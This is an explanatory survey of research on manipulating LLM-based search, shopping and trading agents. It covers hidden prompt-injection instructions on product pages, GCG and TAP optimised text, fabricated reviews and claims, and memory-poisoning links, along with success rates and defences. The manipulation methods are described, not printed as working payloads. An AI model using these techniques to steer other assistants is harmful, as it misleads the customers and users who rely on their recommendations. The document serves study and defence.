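Suppose a customer asks for a quiet blender under £100. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, describe a typical sequence, which at the time closely resembled the design of Microsoft's Bing Chat. With some details from later studies, it goes roughly like this:

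1. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "quietest blenders". The seller can't change these queries, but she can guess them and use the same words on her page.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. To get on it, she needs ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO), such as clear page titles and links from other sites.
3. Software extracts the text of the pages and passes some or all of it to the model, sometimes after another model has summarised it. Text that shoppers never see, such as image descriptions or white letters on a white background, can survive this step, while useful text far down the page may not.
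4. The model ranks the products. The seller's claims compete with those on other pages and with what the model learned about brands in training.
5. The model writes the answer and cites some of the pages. A sentence from the seller's page may reappear as if it were the assistant's own judgement.

Most experiments skip the first two steps. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the standard test keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds that researchers often neglect the third step, where the page's structure and the model's limited context matter. Keeping the pages fixed shows that the edited text caused the change in ranking, but the success rates apply only to pages that have already reached the model. If the seller's page reaches the model for 10% of questions and changes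 the answer in 80% of those cases, it changes 8% of all answers.

### Four kinds of text

The seller can put four kinds of text on her page:

- Ordinary copy presents true facts clearly or persuasively. She might move the noise level to the top of the page, under a heading that matches the customer's question.
- Fabricated evidence gives the model false information. She might invent a noise test or a customer review, or present her own page as an independent buyer's guide.
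- Hidden instructions tell the model what to recommend, in a place where shoppers won't notice them. This is indirect prompt injection, but here it changes a recommendation instead of triggering an action such as sending an email.
- Machine-optimised text comes from a program that tries many versions and keeps the ones that raise the product's rank. It may be gibberish, like the strings that GCG produces, or fluent sales copy.

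One text can belong to several of these groups. A program that searches for fluent copy may well produce false claims or commands, because it keeps any wording that changes the model's recommendation.

### Where promotion becomes manipulation

Hidden commands are fairly clearly manipulation, but researchers disagree about whether other changes to web pages are. Aggarwal and colleagues present rewriting as a way for small businesses to compete. When they rewrote all five pages behind an answer to cite more sources, the page Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible, and the page ranked first became 30.3% less visible. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) likewise claims that its method makes pages more visible without making the answers less useful.

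But some of this supposedly honest rewriting comes close to fabrication. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model add statistics, quotations and sources to pages. In one example, a page about robots gained a claim of a 70% increase over the last decade. Unless someone checks such a figure, the page's owner may be publishing an invented fact.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that search companies have long encouraged sites to use their customers' words, and that doing so also makes an attack on a language model stronger. When the planted text closely matched the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only product mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with at most 9% otherwise. A platform that wanted to ban only the dishonest cases would have to find out which claims were true.

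*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite of a product page as harmful if the result is to raise a product that fails one of the customer's requirements or is worse for the customer than the best one available. This test captures what matters to the customer, but it is very broad, because even an honest improvement to the second-best blender's page would count as harmful if the blender moved up the list.

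*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to judge whether a description was meant to influence a ranking system or to inform a buyer. With its threshold set to flag 6% of unedited descriptions, the model flagged 76% of those rewritten to include quotations but only 10% of those rewritten in an authoritative tone, although both kinds of rewriting raised products' ranks. Intent is evidently hard to judge from the text alone.

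### The first experiments

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for rewriting a page so that it features more prominently in a language model's answer. They collected 10,000 questions, kept 1,000 of them for testing, and gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each. For every question, they picked one page at random and rewrote it in nine different styles. Their main measure was

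visibility = sum of [words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)] / total words in the answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page. In a five-sentence answer, the first sentence has a weight of 0.82 and the last a weight of 0.37. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that they added up to 100 across all the pages behind an answer.

Unedited pages averaged 19.3 points, about a fifth of the total. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Repeating keywords from the question, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7. The score measures how much attention a page gets in the answer, not whether the answer recommends the product, so a page about a blender would also score well if the answer cited it at length for the blender's faults.

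The researchers didn't use any model's responses to guide the rewriting, so the texts weren't tailored to one model and then transferred to another. Some of the styles also worked on Perplexity's live search service, where quotations improved visibility by 22%. The study didn't compare rival products built on one base model.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used GCG, a jailbreaking method, to promote products. They gave Llama 2 descriptions of ten fictional coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. GCG then searched for tokens that made the model list a chosen machine first. After 100 rounds, a $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended reached first place.

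The text's effect depended heavily on details of the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the ten products, the text raised the expensive machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs. A text built the same way for an $89 machine that usually came second lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Both texts became much more reliable when the researchers also shuffled the products during the search for the wording. Two shops that ran Llama 2 but listed their products in different orders could therefore have reacted differently to a text built without this shuffling. Kumar and Lakkaraju tested only Llama 2 and relied on Zou and colleagues' jailbreak results for evidence of transfer to other models.

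In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used real manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. They gave the first product in an answer 8 points, the second 7 and so on. They then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score using TAP, an automated rewriting method that Hofer and colleagues later used for injections. The product's rank guided the rewriting. The promoted products' scores rose by an average of 5.00 points on GPT-4 Turbo and 6.02 on Llama 3 70B.

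They also mixed and matched product names and page texts to see which mattered more. For ordinary pages, GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on the name and hardly at all on the text, but planted text could move its lowest-ranked products most of the way up the list. A model that largely ignores sales copy may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack.

To test whether the attack transfers, Pfrommer and colleagues put the texts built for GPT-4 Turbo on live web pages and gave the links to Sonar Large Online, a model Perplexity had connected to the web. Products gained 2.89 points on average, or 54% of the distance to first place, compared with 83% on GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment changed both the model and the way the text reached it, so it can't show which change weakened the attack. It also didn't include two AI products built on GPT-4 Turbo.

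Nestaas and colleagues attacked live services from the start. They published pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to choose among them. Hidden instructions made one camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable one. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the instructions raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. When several sellers attacked at once, all of them lost recommendations.

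The researchers told Copilot to search their own website because their pages would never have ranked well in a normal search. Only one of their tests, described below, gave several assistants the same planted text in a general search, and it didn't isolate the effect of sharing a base model.

### Repeats on newer models

Nimase and colleagues tested 15 methods, including those of Kumar and Lakkaraju and of Pfrommer and colleagues, under the same conditions. They used 729 target products or other items in 83 lists. Each model ranked every list in ten random orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank. For a list of L items, the score was

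rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

A product that moves from last to first scores 1. In a list of ten, a move from eighth to fifth scores 3/9, or 0.33. The table shows the average gains for some of the methods. The gradient searches and the tree search used only Llama 3.1 8B, and the other models ranked the finished texts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
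|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's gradient search | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| StealthRank, a newer gradient search | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Tree search (TAP) | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Rewrite with quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |

Nimase and colleagues tested Kumar and Lakkaraju's method with a new prompt and ran the search for 500 steps instead of 2,000. Even with the weights of the model they were attacking, they obtained usable text for only 30 of the 729 targets. This does not show that the method fails under its original conditions.

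TAP's texts kept 89% of their gain on Qwen, all of it on Mistral and 54% on GPT-4o mini. Nimase and colleagues' gains are much smaller than those of Pfrommer and colleagues. In a list of ten, a score of 0.179 means a rise of only about 1.6 places. One reason is that Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the lowest-ranked products, which had the most room to rise, while Nimase and colleagues used every product, including those already in first place. On the lists from Pfrommer and colleagues' data, TAP scored 0.32.

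Another result from Nimase and colleagues is more relevant to rivals that share a base model. A set of StealthRank texts scored 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B under StealthRank's own evaluation program. Nimase and colleagues ran the same texts on the same weights with their own program, and the score fell by four-fifths, to 0.05. The programs differed in chat format, product list layout, question wording and how they handled product order. Of the studies here, this comes closest to testing one text on two shops that run the same model in different set-ups.

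Real shops may differ less than the two programs did, because StealthRank's program used the chat format of an older Llama model. The result also applies only to text from a gradient search. All four models in the table received the same ranking prompt, so the TAP results show transfer between models but not between set-ups. The plain rewrites are better evidence about set-ups, because they worked even though the model that wrote them was given neither the ranking prompt nor any of the rankings. Fluent copy therefore probably still works fairly well under a different system prompt. This would be easy to check by running the same texts under ten different shops' prompts.

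*SafeGEO* reports the largest effects of these studies. Wen and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect products and source pages. For each request, they chose three products that were not the best match. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-line seller's page for each one, which was either truthful or deceptive in some way, such as leaving out a limitation or citing vague expert support. The other pages stayed truthful. The table gives the share of cases in which the chosen product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of deceptive page.

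| Model | Truthful page | Deceptive page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

These models come from four developers, and GPT-5.5 hadn't tailored the pages to any of them. The averages also put a lower limit on the overlap. Gemma and Qwen ranked the same cases, so the share in which both put the product in their top three must be at least

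79.6% + 78.3% − 100% = 57.9%

That is 73% of the cases in which the page worked on Gemma, and the true overlap could be higher. Wen and colleagues didn't test two assistants with the same base model, but unrelated models already overlap so much that sharing a base model could add only a limited amount of overlap.

Telling the models to ignore instructions in the sources barely helped, because most of these pages contained none. The deceptive products still reached Gemma's top three 77.4% of the time. Making the models check each important claim against all the sources before ranking worked better, but the rate was still 49.9% on Gemma and 39.1% on Qwen.

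The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. The deceptive page always reached the model, and its false claims were about exactly what the customer had asked for, whereas a real seller would have to guess the customer's requirements. With the deceptive page, the first recommendation failed one of those requirements far more often, but the best product usually stayed in the top three, so a careful customer could still have found it.

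Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They saved the pages that Anthropic's search tools returned for a request, changed one page, and gave the set back to the model as search results. Another model had up to 20 attempts to improve each edit. The hotel, restaurant or other business they had chosen reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, which covered 23 techniques. In new sessions, the winning edits worked again 80.5% of the time on average. Roughly 40% of the trials (0.5 × 0.805) therefore produced an edit that could be expected to work in a new session.

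Ready-made lists and plain claims about rankings generally worked better than instructions. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues had found that explicit instructions worked best on search assistants. Perhaps developers have since made models better at ignoring commands but not much more sceptical of statements, which would fit what Wei and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on Devstral, the *SafeGEO* pages that addressed the model directly were among the most effective, at 95.5%.

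Caville and colleagues optimised the edits for each Claude model separately, using separately collected pages. The 62 successes therefore don't show whether the same text changes both models' recommendations, and the study didn't cover rival products built on either model. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models because OpenAI's and Google's tools didn't let them save the retrieved pages and return edited copies as search results.

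Caville and colleagues cite *C-SEO Bench* (2025), which found that a seller's gains from optimising her pages may not last when several sellers do so at once.

### When assistants read the same page

A seller can reach many assistants with one page if the assistants all find it through the same search index, even when their models come from different developers.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r be the chance that a given assistant retrieves the page, w the chance that the page then works on the first assistant, and c the chance that a page that has worked on the first also works on the second. The chance that it fools both assistants is

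same search results: r × w × c

unrelated search results: r × r × w × c

Sharing search results therefore multiplies the chance by 1/r, while sharing a model multiplies it by at most 1/c, since c cannot exceed 1. Sharing search results matters more whenever r is smaller than c, which is likely for a page competing with thousands of others.

Suppose the page reaches an assistant for 10% of questions and works 80% of the time. Let c be 73%, the lower limit for Gemma and Qwen in *SafeGEO*.

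| What the two assistants share | Chance that the page fools both |
|---|---|
| Neither search results nor model | 0.6% |
| Model only, with perfect transfer | 0.8% |
| Search results only | 5.8% |
| Both, with perfect transfer | 8.0% |

Real search results from different engines are rarely unrelated, since a page that ranks well on one often ranks well on another. If the second assistant finds the page half the time when the first one does, sharing search results only doubles the risk. Assistants that use the same index can also see different pages if they rewrite the question differently. For text from a gradient search, c is probably close to zero between unrelated models, so the model matters more than the index.

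Nestaas and colleagues tried something similar on live services. They added a footnote to their research group's GitHub page, falsely claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group. The page was already among the top search results for the group's name. GPT-4o repeated the claim when asked about the group, and so did Perplexity, both in its default mode and when running Claude 3 Opus. Switching models within Perplexity didn't prevent the error, but it presumably left most of the search system in place.

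The planted page also affected Bing Copilot, which often failed to cite the group's main website. Copilot and Perplexity use different search indices, so the page succeeded by ranking well in both. This was one page on an obscure subject, where few other sources could contradict it. A false claim about a popular blender would compete with more sources.

The hidden text can also be on a page the seller doesn't own. In another test, Nestaas and colleagues hid instructions on one page for Copilot to cite a particular news site and ignore its rivals. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when the attack was on a product's own page. It worked considerably more often on Perplexity. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot didn't mention the page with the hidden text.

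Search systems can also filter out text that would have changed the language model's recommendation. Nimase and colleagues tested their texts on a cross-encoder, a smaller model that scores how well each product matches the query. Adding quotations raised products' ranks on all four language models but lowered them on the cross-encoder, with a score of −0.103. If an assistant used such a model to choose which pages to read, the quotations could keep the seller's page out. Caville and colleagues mention similar findings for attacks that work when researchers give them directly to the model. Two firms with the same language model could therefore differ in their exposure if they select pages differently.

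There seems to be no public count of which assistants share a search index, so nobody can say how much of the market one planted page could reach. Caville and colleagues' *SearchGEO* project measures corrupted recommendations across several search systems. To separate the effect of a shared model from that of a shared search index, a researcher could run two models on each of two indices and plant one page for an invented product. The researcher would then record how often each of the four combinations retrieves the page and, when it does, how often it recommends the product.

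## Sellers, shopping agents and search companies under manipulation

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain planted a false article on his own website to see whether live AI assistants would repeat it. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing the article, which named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Google's Gemini chatbot, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

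One page changed the answers of three products from two companies that train their own models. The test doesn't show why Claude's answer didn't change. Claude's search tool may have missed the page, or the model may have read it and not relied on it. Germain had also picked a subject on which no other page contradicted his.

In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes how Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon tried to take his title by publishing a page that ranked her first. The assistant she was trying to fool still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

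Germain says that when he contacted Google and OpenAI, they told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Companies that promote themselves to assistants

Businesses were doing the same thing before Germain tried it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the first public reports to May 2025, when practitioners noticed that AI Overviews cited lists in which a company ranked itself the best in its field. In his interview, Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of searches for the best product of some type. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is hard to check. He also found an AI answer about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online.

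Google spokesperson Jennifer Kutz said in April 2026 that the company has robust protections against common forms of manipulation in search and Gemini. She also said Google knew about the low-quality lists, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026).

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a different method, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour that company weeks later in a conversation about something else.

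Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in links people had received by email. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website probably helped the method spread. Microsoft says the companies targeted every major AI platform, and lists link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

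These numbers count attempts. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time but gives no rates, so the report doesn't show how many assistants any one company influenced.

The method exploits features of the product more than weaknesses of the model. If two shops run the same model but only one has an assistant that accepts pre-filled requests and keeps a memory, only that shop is exposed. The seller's words also reach the model as if the user had typed them, so a model trained to trust its user more than a web page may not treat them as suspicious.

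Microsoft responded with filters for known attacks, monitoring, measures to separate users' instructions from outside content, and settings that let people see and delete what Copilot remembers. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

### A game between two sellers

Nestaas and colleagues asked search assistants to recommend one of four rival products and varied how many of the four product pages contained hidden instructions. A seller won more recommendations by adding these instructions than by leaving them out, whatever the other sellers did. But when all four sellers added them, each did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained them.

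Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, turned it into a model with two sellers who divide a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. A seller whose attack is the only one to succeed takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the answers are worse and customers trust them less. On average, each seller earns

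neither attacks: 1/2

only this seller attacks: 1/2 + p/2 − c

only the rival attacks: (1 − p)/2

both attack: 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c

Suppose customers who ask an assistant about blenders bring in £1,000 of profit a month. An attack costs £50 a month and works 80% of the time, and the market loses half its value if both sellers' attacks succeed. The table shows the blender seller's monthly profit first and her rival's second.

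| | Rival stays honest | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays honest | £500, £500 | £100, £850 |
| Seller attacks | £850, £100 | £290, £290 |

She earns more by attacking whether her rival is honest (£850 instead of £500) or attacks too (£290 instead of £100). He faces the same choice, so both attack and earn £290 each, instead of the £500 each they would earn if both were honest.

The invented cost is plausible, since Hu cites costs of about $15, $50 and $450 for the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, depending on the model provider. The success rate is also consistent with Nestaas and colleagues' results for pages that had already reached the assistant.

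### Whether restraint can last

The two sellers meet every month, so each can punish the other later. Suppose they both stay honest until one attacks, and from then on both attack forever. Let δ be what a pound of next month's profit is worth to a seller today. Honesty pays if

δ ≥ (profit from attacking alone − honest profit) / (profit from attacking alone − profit when both attack)

In the example, this is (850 − 500) / (850 − 290) = 0.625. Most businesses would value a pound received next month at much more than 63p today, so the sellers should find it easy to hold back.

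But this assumes that the rival notices an attack at once, which Hu also assumes and describes as the best case for cooperation. If the rival needs n months to notice, the attacker first earns n months of high profits, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.625. Suppose δ is 0.9, perhaps because the assistant's developer may change the model and end the contest. The firms can then sustain restraint if the rival notices within four months (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), but not if it takes five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A competitor that sees only a fall in its sales could easily take five months to discover hidden text on another firm's page.

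Hu finds that a partial defence can make attacks more tempting. If the search company cuts the success rate in the example from 80% to 60%, the δ required for restraint rises from 0.625 to 0.641. At 40%, it is back at 0.625. Weaker attacks earn sellers less, but they also make a war between sellers less damaging, so sellers have less to fear from starting one. Only a much stronger defence helps, such as one that cuts the success rate to 20%, which lowers the required δ to about 0.45.

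The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions, such as identical products and a single winner who takes every customer. Real markets also have more sellers, which probably makes restraint harder, since one seller who abandons it can be enough to make the others retaliate.

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cautions that Nestaas and colleagues' experiments don't establish what would happen on the open web. It recommends testing each method with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the competing pages rewritten.

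*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes a similar experiment with ordinary rewriting instead of hidden commands. The share of competitors who rewrote their pages ranged from 0 to 80%. Every existing rewriting method brought less visibility as more competitors rewrote their pages. At 80%, pages rewritten in a single style did worse than unedited pages did when nobody was rewriting. But sellers who left their pages unedited also lost visibility once their competitors rewrote theirs. The result has the same pattern as the blender table, even though the sellers did nothing that a search company would clearly call an attack.

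The outcome of such a contest can depend on the model behind the assistant. Nestaas and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo choose between news plugins, add-ons that fetch articles. One plugin promised balanced news from many sources, and the others each drew on a single outlet. Claude normally chose the balanced plugin. A single attacking plugin could override this preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the balanced plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the balanced plugin, and the single-outlet plugins always gained by attacking. If sellers all attack, they may therefore lose customers who use Claude to a competitor that didn't attack, while on GPT-4 Turbo they mostly hurt each other.

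### Rewarding sellers for checkable facts

In Hu's model, the search company only affects how often attacks succeed and what they cost. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) makes the company a player too. In its simulation, an automated seller rewrites pages to win more citations, the company adjusts its defence, and the seller rewrites the pages again.

With a standard defence that warned the model about manipulation, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims over five rounds, and both the pages and the answers ended up worse than if nobody had rewritten anything. Removing suspicious pages was too indiscriminate, leaving page owners with about half of their original visibility when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered shopping questions.

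Under Xu and colleagues' alternative, the company also rewards sellers. It compares the new version of a page with the old one and gives credit for each checkable fact that the old version supports and the new one makes more prominent. An earphone seller would get credit for moving the eight-hour battery life to the top but none for adding "expert-recommended". The company subtracts the credit from a suspicion score and shows the model the pages with the lowest scores first. On the same shopping questions, this cut the rewritten pages' visibility by 14.4% and left it 2.2% above its original level.

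These two percentages add up to a total score of 16.6, while no other defence scored above 0.7 in this test. The total is a questionable measure because it can be high only if the rewritten pages would have gained a lot of visibility without any defence. The averages imply that this gain would have been about 19% for pages rewritten under the reward scheme and about 1% for pages rewritten under the warning. Part of the high score therefore comes from sellers getting better at rewriting. Another language model rated the answers at 0.520 on average, compared with 0.515 for the next-best defences, so customers did not get the much better answers that would make this acceptable.

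The scheme also assumes that the old version of the page is true. A seller who invents a battery life when she first publishes her page could later earn credit for making that claim more prominent. Checking facts against other websites can also be exploited. When the simulated seller could set up a second page to support its false claims, a substantial share of them escaped detection. The scheme still did better than the plain warning when a seller knew how it worked and tried to exploit it.

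### What shopping agents buy

Some assistants make purchases as well as recommendations. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what makes such agents choose a product. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers created 500 random versions of the page for each of eight product categories by shuffling the positions, changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

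They analyzed the purchases with a standard model of choice:

chance of buying product j = e^U(j) / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

U is a product's total appeal, and each feature adds to it or subtracts from it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.897 to U, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by e^1.897, or about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its odds to 6.7 to 9, or a 42.6% chance. The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

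| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The three models come from different developers, but each change moved all of them in the same direction. All three also preferred cheaper products and products with more reviews. A seller who used fake reviews to raise her average rating by a tenth of a star would therefore gain with all three agents, without needing to know which model a customer used. The "Overall Pick" label would help her even more with Claude and Gemini, but she would have to get the shop to award it.

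The models differed much more on position. The next table uses the published estimates to calculate how eight identical products would share the sales.

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

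If position had no effect, each position would get 12.5%. A seller who pays for the top left corner would triple her share among customers who use GPT-4.1 and gain almost nothing from other customers.

Two agents that share a model may still favour products in different positions. When Allouah and colleagues showed Claude a web page with products in a grid, it favoured the middle columns, but when they gave it a ranked list of product data, it favoured the first product. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in either format.

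An update can also change what an agent buys. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. An update could therefore make one position-based trick stop working, and another start working, on the agents of every firm that rents the model at once.

For some products, switching models changed sales as much as a successful manipulation might. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini bought it only about 25%. Some stapler brands had no sales.

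The researchers then let a seller respond. A language model received one product's details and the sales figures of all eight products, and rewrote the product's description without inventing features. After one attempt, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. But 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer showed no significant change, while an iPhone cover with a new description gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

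Phone covers were the only category in which two of the three buyers responded strongly. The experiment didn't test whether one description works on several models, because the researchers measured each buyer's sales first and then had the description written for that buyer. The results might suggest that rewritten descriptions work only on particular models, but testing this would require showing each finished description to all three buyers.

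The results are for models from 2025 and a shop without product pages, where the agent sees everything on one screen. A real agent might open product pages and read reviews, which would give it a better chance of noticing a false claim but also expose it to more text written by strangers.

### Search rules and consumer law

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its search policies. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the definition previously didn't mention AI. Google says it already enforced the rule and has only made it clearer, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

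The policies also ban specific techniques, such as hiding white text on a page and showing search engines different content than people see. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. It can lower a site's rank or remove the site from its results.

In the blender example, the seller gains £350 a month by attacking if her rival stays honest. If Google catches 10% of attackers each month, being caught would have to cost her at least £3,500, or seven months of honest profit, to make the attack unprofitable on average. Losing her place in the search results for a year might be enough, but losing it for a week would not.

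It is not publicly known how often Google catches anyone steering its AI answers. Gizmodo mentions no site that Google has penalised for this. It reports that Google withdrew some AI Overviews on health in January after *The Guardian* found them inaccurate, but that did not penalise a seller.

Google's rule also covers only its own search. A page that Google removes can still reach an assistant that uses another search index, and the rule doesn't cover buttons that plant a memory in ChatGPT or Copilot. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a firm could even exploit the penalties by using banned techniques to promote a competitor, in the hope that the search engine will punish the competitor.

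Consumer law probably already applies to some of this content. In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake reviews and prohibits businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent. A seller who invents reviews would break the rule whether a person or an agent reads them, and one who presents her own list of the best blenders as an independent guide might too. An instruction to an assistant placed in a link is a harder case because it makes no claim to the shopper.

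The companies behind the assistants might also be liable. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Germain suggests it may not cover AI answers, because the company itself is then speaking to the customer. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* describes a fragmented Australian system in which several kinds of regulation might apply, but the response to a problem affecting search as a whole may be slow.

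## Trading agents built on similar models

A trading agent's mistakes can harm strangers as well as its own customer, because its orders move the price at which everyone else trades, whereas a shopping agent's mistakes mainly harm its own customer.

Trading agents built on similar models can cause trouble in two ways. They may all make the same trade in response to the same genuine news, or an attacker may change what they read so that they all make the same mistake. Evidence for one danger is often presented as evidence for the other, but the two have different causes and partly different remedies.

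### From a shared input to a price

Both dangers follow the same path:

1. The agents receive information, such as a headline, recent prices or an analyst's rating.
2. Each agent's model forms a view, for example that a share is worth more than it costs.
3. The set-up turns the view into an order. It may limit the size of the trade, spread it over several days, or force a sale after a loss.
4. Buying and selling orders partly cancel out, and the rest move the price. The agents then read the new price, and the process starts again.

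An attacker interferes at the first step. For the last step, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a simple rule:

new price = old price + k × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

Here k describes how easily orders move the price. Suppose 1,000 agents each trade 20 shares and k is $0.10. If half buy and half sell, the price stays the same. If all sell, it falls by $2. If an attacker fools a single agent into selling while the others do nothing, the price falls by a fifth of a cent.

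An attacker who has shorted 10,000 shares would make $20 from fooling one agent and $20,000 from fooling them all, and therefore needs an exploit that works on many agents. These figures leave out the effect of the attacker's own trades and of investors who buy the share because it has become cheap.

### When mistakes cancel out

If agents make unrelated mistakes, some buy too much while others sell too much, and the average mistake is small. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's mistake, n the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between two agents' mistakes. Then

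variance of the average mistake = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first part shrinks as n grows, but the second part stays the same. Suppose the amount each agent buys or sells in excess has a standard deviation of $100. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average excess is 10,000 × (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 5,050, so its standard deviation is about $71. The table gives this standard deviation for other cases.

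| Number of agents | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $32 | $44 | $74 |
| 100 | $10 | $33 | $71 |
| 1,000 | $3 | $32 | $71 |

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, going from 100 agents to 1,000 barely reduces the variance of their average output. However many agents there are, their average varies at least as much as the average of 1/0.5 = 2 independent agents. As with the ten shops' assistants, testing one agent alone would not reveal the correlation.

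### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues estimated this correlation for real language models. They gave seven models 64 scenarios about a share, varying the gap between its price and its fundamental value (what it is really worth), the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers used its average trade.

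A good trader buys shares priced below their value, so the researchers subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the remainders. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models would not bring the variance below 0.010. That is about 0.48 of the single-model figure, so these models together behave roughly like two independent traders.

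But the remainder isn't all error. If analysts' optimism is a good reason to buy, seven models that all buy for that reason are correlated without being wrong. Jo and colleagues raised a similar objection about hard questions, that models can agree because of what the test contains.

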